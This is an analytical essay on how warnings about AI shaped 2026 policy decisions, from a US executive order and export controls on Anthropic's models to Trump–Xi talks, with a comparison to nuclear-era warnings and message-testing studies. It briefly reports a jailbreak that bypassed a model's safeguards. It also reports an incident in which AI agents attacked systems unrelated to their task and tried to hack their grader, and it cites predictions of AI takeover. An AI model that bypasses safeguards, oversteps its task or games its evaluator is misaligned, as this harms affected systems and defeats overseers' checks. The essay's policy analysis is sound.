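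ControlAI has also drafted legislation. It presented a full bill to the Prime Minister's office, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ControlAI bill aimed at preventing anyone from developing superintelligence. Sobel's decision is unusually closely linked to ControlAI's message because the campaigners wrote the bill. But his decision has little practical effect, because bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

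British politicians were hearing similar warnings from more official sources. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax, cited him in a question to the government that the Lords scheduled for debate in January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July a Labour peer, Luciana Berger, was leading ControlAI's push to have AI recognised as a security threat. The briefings probably made some members more willing to speak, but MI5's warning gave them a respectable reason to do so, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

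### Mythos and the June executive order

American officials responded much faster to what AI models could already do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a Claude model that could find security flaws in software by itself. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected companies. Within three days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*.

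Vance's alarm is better documented than his response to *AI 2027*. According to the Wall Street Journal article in SarkariForms, a White House briefing contributed to his alarm. On a call with the heads of the largest AI companies that month, he warned that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments couldn't handle. A scenario about superintelligence may also have worried him, but he warned the companies about a threat to services that voters use regularly.

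Bessent's concerns reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI. She was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Pentagon had earlier declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were in court. On 17 April, Wiles and Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A Trump adviser explained the meeting in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) by saying that "everyone's complaining" and that Wiles had to work out which claims were nonsense.

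On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its stated reason is that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises "new national security considerations". Most of it concerns defending computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence and does not mention extinction or loss of human control.

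Mythos clearly influenced the debate, but it is harder to tell whether the order depended on it. Platformer attributes the change of policy to Mythos alone. But *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that one source told Axios a plan for safety reviews was in the works before Mythos came out. Both accounts could be partly right if officials already had a plan and Mythos made it more urgent. Mythos seems most likely to have shaped the cyber test, since a general plan to review new models could have covered many other dangers.

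Officials also disagreed about how to respond to the danger. According to TechCentral.ie, some, including the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions because they feared China would get the technology. Wiles and Bessent preferred voluntary early access. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led Trump's AI policy, said that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that he didn't think it was one.

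Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The warning had led to an order for him to sign, but a few people with access to him then helped to weaken it.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

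Ten days after the order, the government took a much less voluntary step. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on a jailbreak, a way to bypass those safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

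Cai and Haslett (2026) describe what followed in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Bessent, Wiles and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, met the next morning. A White House official said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Officials then spoke to Amodei on three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials were not persuaded and asked him to withdraw the model.

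At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

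Officials gave two kinds of reason, one of which was the danger of the models. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House first. Both accounts could be true, since a call could have prompted the evaluation.

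The other reason was Anthropic's behaviour. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and paused access, "this would have never happened". If that's true, the decision required both the jailbreak report and Anthropic's refusal to pause access.

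Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that the demonstration had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had an obvious interest and chose which expert to consult, but the government has not published the evidence that would answer Anthropic and Moussouris. The case for influence doesn't depend on who was right, because mistaken beliefs can also change decisions.

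Some people suspected that the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon had led to the controls. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports pushback on that idea and says officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The quarrel may still have made officials readier to distrust the company, but it had been going on for months, so it can't explain why they acted on that Friday.

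Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and work with the government on them. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process in the June order.

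### Trump, Xi and guardrails

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries, as the leading AI powers, needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the day of his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

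The pattern continued in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

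Bessent gave the most specific account afterwards, saying that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation and that competition did not affect this. In the same interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

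It is hard to trace any of this to a particular warning. A warning from people in the American technology industry who wanted development to slow down had no visible effect. Both leaders rebuffed them, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The agreement on military decisions also had a precedent from November 2024, well before Mythos, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same summits, the governments were negotiating over tariffs and military crisis communications, so an AI channel was easy to add, and each side might have wanted one anyway.

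### How closely decisions can be tied to each warning

| Warning | Did it reach the leader? | Did it change a feeling or belief? | Did that alter a decision? | Would the decision otherwise have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mission: Impossible* (Biden) | Yes | Somewhat, according to an aide | No direct evidence | Very unlikely |
| *AI 2027* (Vance) | Probably | Unknown | None identified | Cannot be judged |
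| *The AI Doc* | No known case | Unknown | None identified | Cannot be judged |
| ControlAI's briefings | Yes, for over 150 legislators | Probably for some | Yes, for Sobel's bill | Yes for the bill; unclear for government policy |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Yes, for Vance and Bessent | Yes | Probably, the June order | Probably later or less focused on hacking |
| Amazon's jailbreak report | Yes, for senior officials | Yes | Yes, the export controls | Very probably |
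| Warnings before the Trump–Xi talks | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged |

Amazon's report has the strongest link to a major decision, partly because Lutnick's letter came less than a day later, which leaves few other likely causes. Biden, by contrast, held months of meetings before he signed his order. The officials who received Amazon's report also took part in the response.

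This doesn't prove that demonstrations persuade leaders better than films or briefings do. Lutnick could act with one letter under existing law, while a British backbencher who believes everything ControlAI says can do little more than sign a statement or introduce a bill that will fail. ControlAI also asks for much more, a ban on a technology nobody has built yet. The jailbreak report raised a factual question that the NSA could check overnight, much as *WarGames* had for Reagan's officials. But official confirmation isn't always enough, as Washington's response to nuclear winter shows.

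The demonstrations also changed policy only on the danger they showed. The June order and the export controls concern hacking and the spread of powerful models to adversaries. People who fear that AI will escape human control can call these measures a start, but so far no American decision in 2026 has been linked to that fear in a comparable way.

The largest gap in the record is what Trump saw or believed. Reporters have reconstructed the June calls almost hour by hour, but mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom were feuding over who should lead on AI. E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* describes Bessent's complaint that Cairncross was moving too slowly, the kind of story one side tells about the other. These accounts reveal a good deal about what Bessent and Vance feared but very little about Trump. Drafts of the executive order from before April would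 help most, because they could show whether its cyber test predated Mythos.

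## What carries over from nuclear war to AI

Campaigners who want a *Day After* for AI are relying on an argument from analogy, which has three premises:

1. Vivid and credible warnings moved leaders to reduce the nuclear danger.
2. Campaigners and scientists can make the danger from AI vivid and credible in the same way.
3. The people who control AI would respond as the nuclear leaders did.

### Objections to each premise

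The record of the 1980s supports only a weak version of the first premise. Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before he saw the film, and there is no direct evidence that climate models altered any of Gorbachev's decisions. Hiroshima offers better support for the premise. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, describes how the bomb's spectacular impact led governments to consider extreme proposals between 1944 and 1951. Under the Baruch Plan, for example, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an arms race followed.

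Hiroshima also provides the main objection to the second premise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that people in 1983 had seen pictures of two destroyed cities, and that many millions had lived through the Second World War. A film about an AI takeover could be just as vivid, but viewers might treat it as science fiction because nobody has seen one happen.

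Reagan and the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might happen even though, like an AI catastrophe, it never had. AI researchers also have small real incidents to study. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

The third premise is doubtful because a frightened leader may decide that his own side has to build the technology first. But Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident, together with the speed at which AI now helps build new AI, convinced him that companies must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. This is his own account of his motives, and he had warned about AI for years, so the incident may have affected when he called for a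 slowdown more than what he believed about AI.

### Where the two dangers differ

| | Nuclear weapons in the 1980s | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past example | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None on a catastrophic scale |
| How the harm would happen | Agreed for blast, fire and radiation; disputed for climate | Disputed |
| Who owns the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| What a country gives up by limiting it | Some military strength | Military strength, medical advances and a great deal of money |
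| How others can check | Count missiles and inspect factories | Count chips; software is much harder to monitor |

Experts disagree about both how an AI catastrophe would happen and how likely one is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Of these, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, while 37 percent thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own. Most (77 percent) said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and opinion may have shifted since the incidents of 2026, which came after the survey.

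Warnings about AI are easier to distrust when they come from the private companies that own it. People accused Sagan of exaggerating, but he didn't own the weapons he warned about. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about future dangers to protect themselves from regulation, much as cigarette companies once spread doubt about cancer research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the companies police themselves. He notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. A self-interested warning can still be true, but the self-interest gives sceptical officials an easy reason to ignore it.

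In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain. The missiles Reagan and Gorbachev gave up had no civilian use, but a government that slows AI may also delay new medicines. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

AI treaties may be easier to verify than they seem. Inspectors can't count copies of a program, but the largest models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Hatz describes an argument by Baker that this could make AI treaties about as easy to check as some nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly treats nuclear inspections as a strong precedent for enforceable limits. But chips don't give off radiation,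 so they are harder to detect than uranium. And once somebody has released a trained model, people can copy and run it without the chips that produced it.

### Shared danger and technical advice

Smoke from a nuclear war would have chilled the country that started it, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that no winner can escape the risks of AI. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and an argument against American racing suits a country that is behind. Soviet scientists also had mixed motives for promoting nuclear winter, but that didn't make the theory false.

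Leaders also depend on technical advisers in both fields, because very few leaders can check a climate model or an AI evaluation themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its model and argues that AI researchers should help lead the work. A president would have to choose these researchers carefully, since 63 percent of respondents in Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it may also be that worried people read more about what worries them.

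### How alarm can strengthen a race

Fear of AI can strengthen a leader's reasons to race. Suppose a president believes that AI from his own country's companies carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that AI from a rival carries 20 percent. He also believes that if his companies slow down, the rival will build it first. Slowing down then adds 10 percentage points of risk. If a new warning convinces him that both figures are twice as high, slowing down adds 20 points, which gives him a stronger reason to race.

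These numbers are invented, but Amodei's reasoning has the same structure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, so he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

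Others have drawn similar conclusions:

- The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one reason was a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities, would gain irreversible dominance.
- Two months after helping to raise the alarm about Mythos, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported.
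- Anthropic, which warns about AI more than most developers do, has written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said that the previous administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend America's lead.

Trump's case is different because he dismissed the warnings. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but did not want to lose America's edge over China. The race can therefore appeal to people whether or not they fear AI.

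The racing argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that racing leaves the risk from one's own AI unchanged. If haste raised the president's figure for that risk from 10 percent to 20, his advantage would disappear. Second, according to Bauschard, a large American lead could frighten China into attacking Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

The argument's second weak point is its assumption that AI is a weapon that obeys its owner. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI could escape control but assuming that it would serve Beijing faithfully. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which is coming. Still, the lesson a leader takes from a warning probably depends on which danger it makes vivid. A leader would likely see more reason to race an enemy to a model that can break into any bank than to one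 that ignores its instructions.

A joint slowdown would avoid the president's dilemma. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and estimates that the safety measures campaigners now seek would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If so, leaders could adopt those measures without settling the question of China. A real slowdown would be harder to arrange than the INF Treaty. That treaty left both superpowers able to destroy each other many times over, but a leader who believes that second place in AI means permanent defeat would have no comparable safeguard.

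### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Some critics worry that warnings of extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. The table gives the differences between the two groups in one of the first two experiments and in the third, which repeated the questions with 4,800 people.

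| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | −0.42 (just short of significance) | +0.11 (not significant) |

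The significance tests account for the number of comparisons. The only result that suggested distraction was the drop of 0.42, and it disappeared in the larger experiment. Participants also remained more convinced that AI would cause immediate harms than existential ones. The headlines therefore increased belief in the danger they described by at most about 7 percent of the scale's range, and they did not reduce concern about other dangers.

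That is good evidence about individuals but much weaker evidence about governments, because a legislature has limited time and money and may spend them on one danger at the expense of another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the wider distraction argument, which requires several causal links that its supporters haven't established. For example, some say that talk of extinction attracted investment to AI, but ChatGPT could have caused both.

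Trippenbach and colleagues asked instead which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people sets of four messages from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages, so it can't show how much any of them would change behaviour, and even the message that came last might have some effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public, and they say that *The Day After* affected opinion and policy, which is a stronger claim than the surveys of 1983 support.

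They hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for stronger regulation of AI in general. This is plausible, but a voter worried about her job may want retraining or unemployment benefits, which would not make AI systems easier to control. In focus groups, people who cared about their jobs seldom connected the risk to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

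A message can also combine the two kinds of danger. In July and August 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present harms, moving on to the Hugging Face incident and ending with future catastrophe. This sequence appealed to all four groups, but a favourable reaction in a focus group is weak evidence that a message would change votes.

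An experiment on climate change is another reason for caution. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter as if from someone in the future, sometimes their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

### Tests on policymakers and experts

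Researchers have run far fewer experiments on people with power. In one, they emailed legislators about AI and recorded which legislators clicked on a link. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged the legislators as much as expert information did. A click shows that a message got a legislator's attention, but it is weak evidence of what the legislator believes or how they will vote.

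Field tried to change experts' minds directly. Each participant read one of four passages, including a measured argument by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size would fail more than half the time to detect an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, and the average effect in vividness experiments is only 0.31. Field's result therefore can't rule out a modest effect.

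Many officials may not have heard the argument. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's few hundred most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This is a campaigner's guess, but the essay also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* explains that the group asks British legislators to take a public position so that others can see they share the concern. Public positions might help even if the briefings change nobody's mind, because a worried legislator may stay silent until she knows that colleagues agree.

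### What an overstated warning costs

A scientist's warning that a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening may look foolish even if it is correct, because the disaster probably won't happen. A warning can also look foolish because it led people to prevent the disaster. Scientists can reduce this problem by stating the probability and explaining what would change it. They have less excuse if they present an extreme case as the likely one, as some did with nuclear winter before milder results appeared.

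Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether officials trust AI researchers less after such a revision. There is a hint in Field's survey, where one respondent dismissed a passage as having "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Trump's complaint about things that won't happen came after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Trump and the respondent both found the warnings implausible from the start, rather than after a prediction had failed, and more careful wording might not have changed their minds.

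Calls for action can also come too early. Amodei writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI "made little sense", because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Supporters of a pause could reply that it is easier to agree on one before companies have so much money at stake. But an official who rejected the idea in 2023 and saw no catastrophe follow may be slower to listen now.

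Evidence from AI systems avoids part of this problem. Nobody could test nuclear winter without a nuclear war, but researchers can examine what an AI agent did and often run the test again. If a company exaggerates, outsiders with access to the records can say so. But this evidence shows only what today's systems do, and the frightening part is usually a prediction. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a period ending in September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Because he was predicting what AI could do, evaluators can check his prediction without waiting for an attack.
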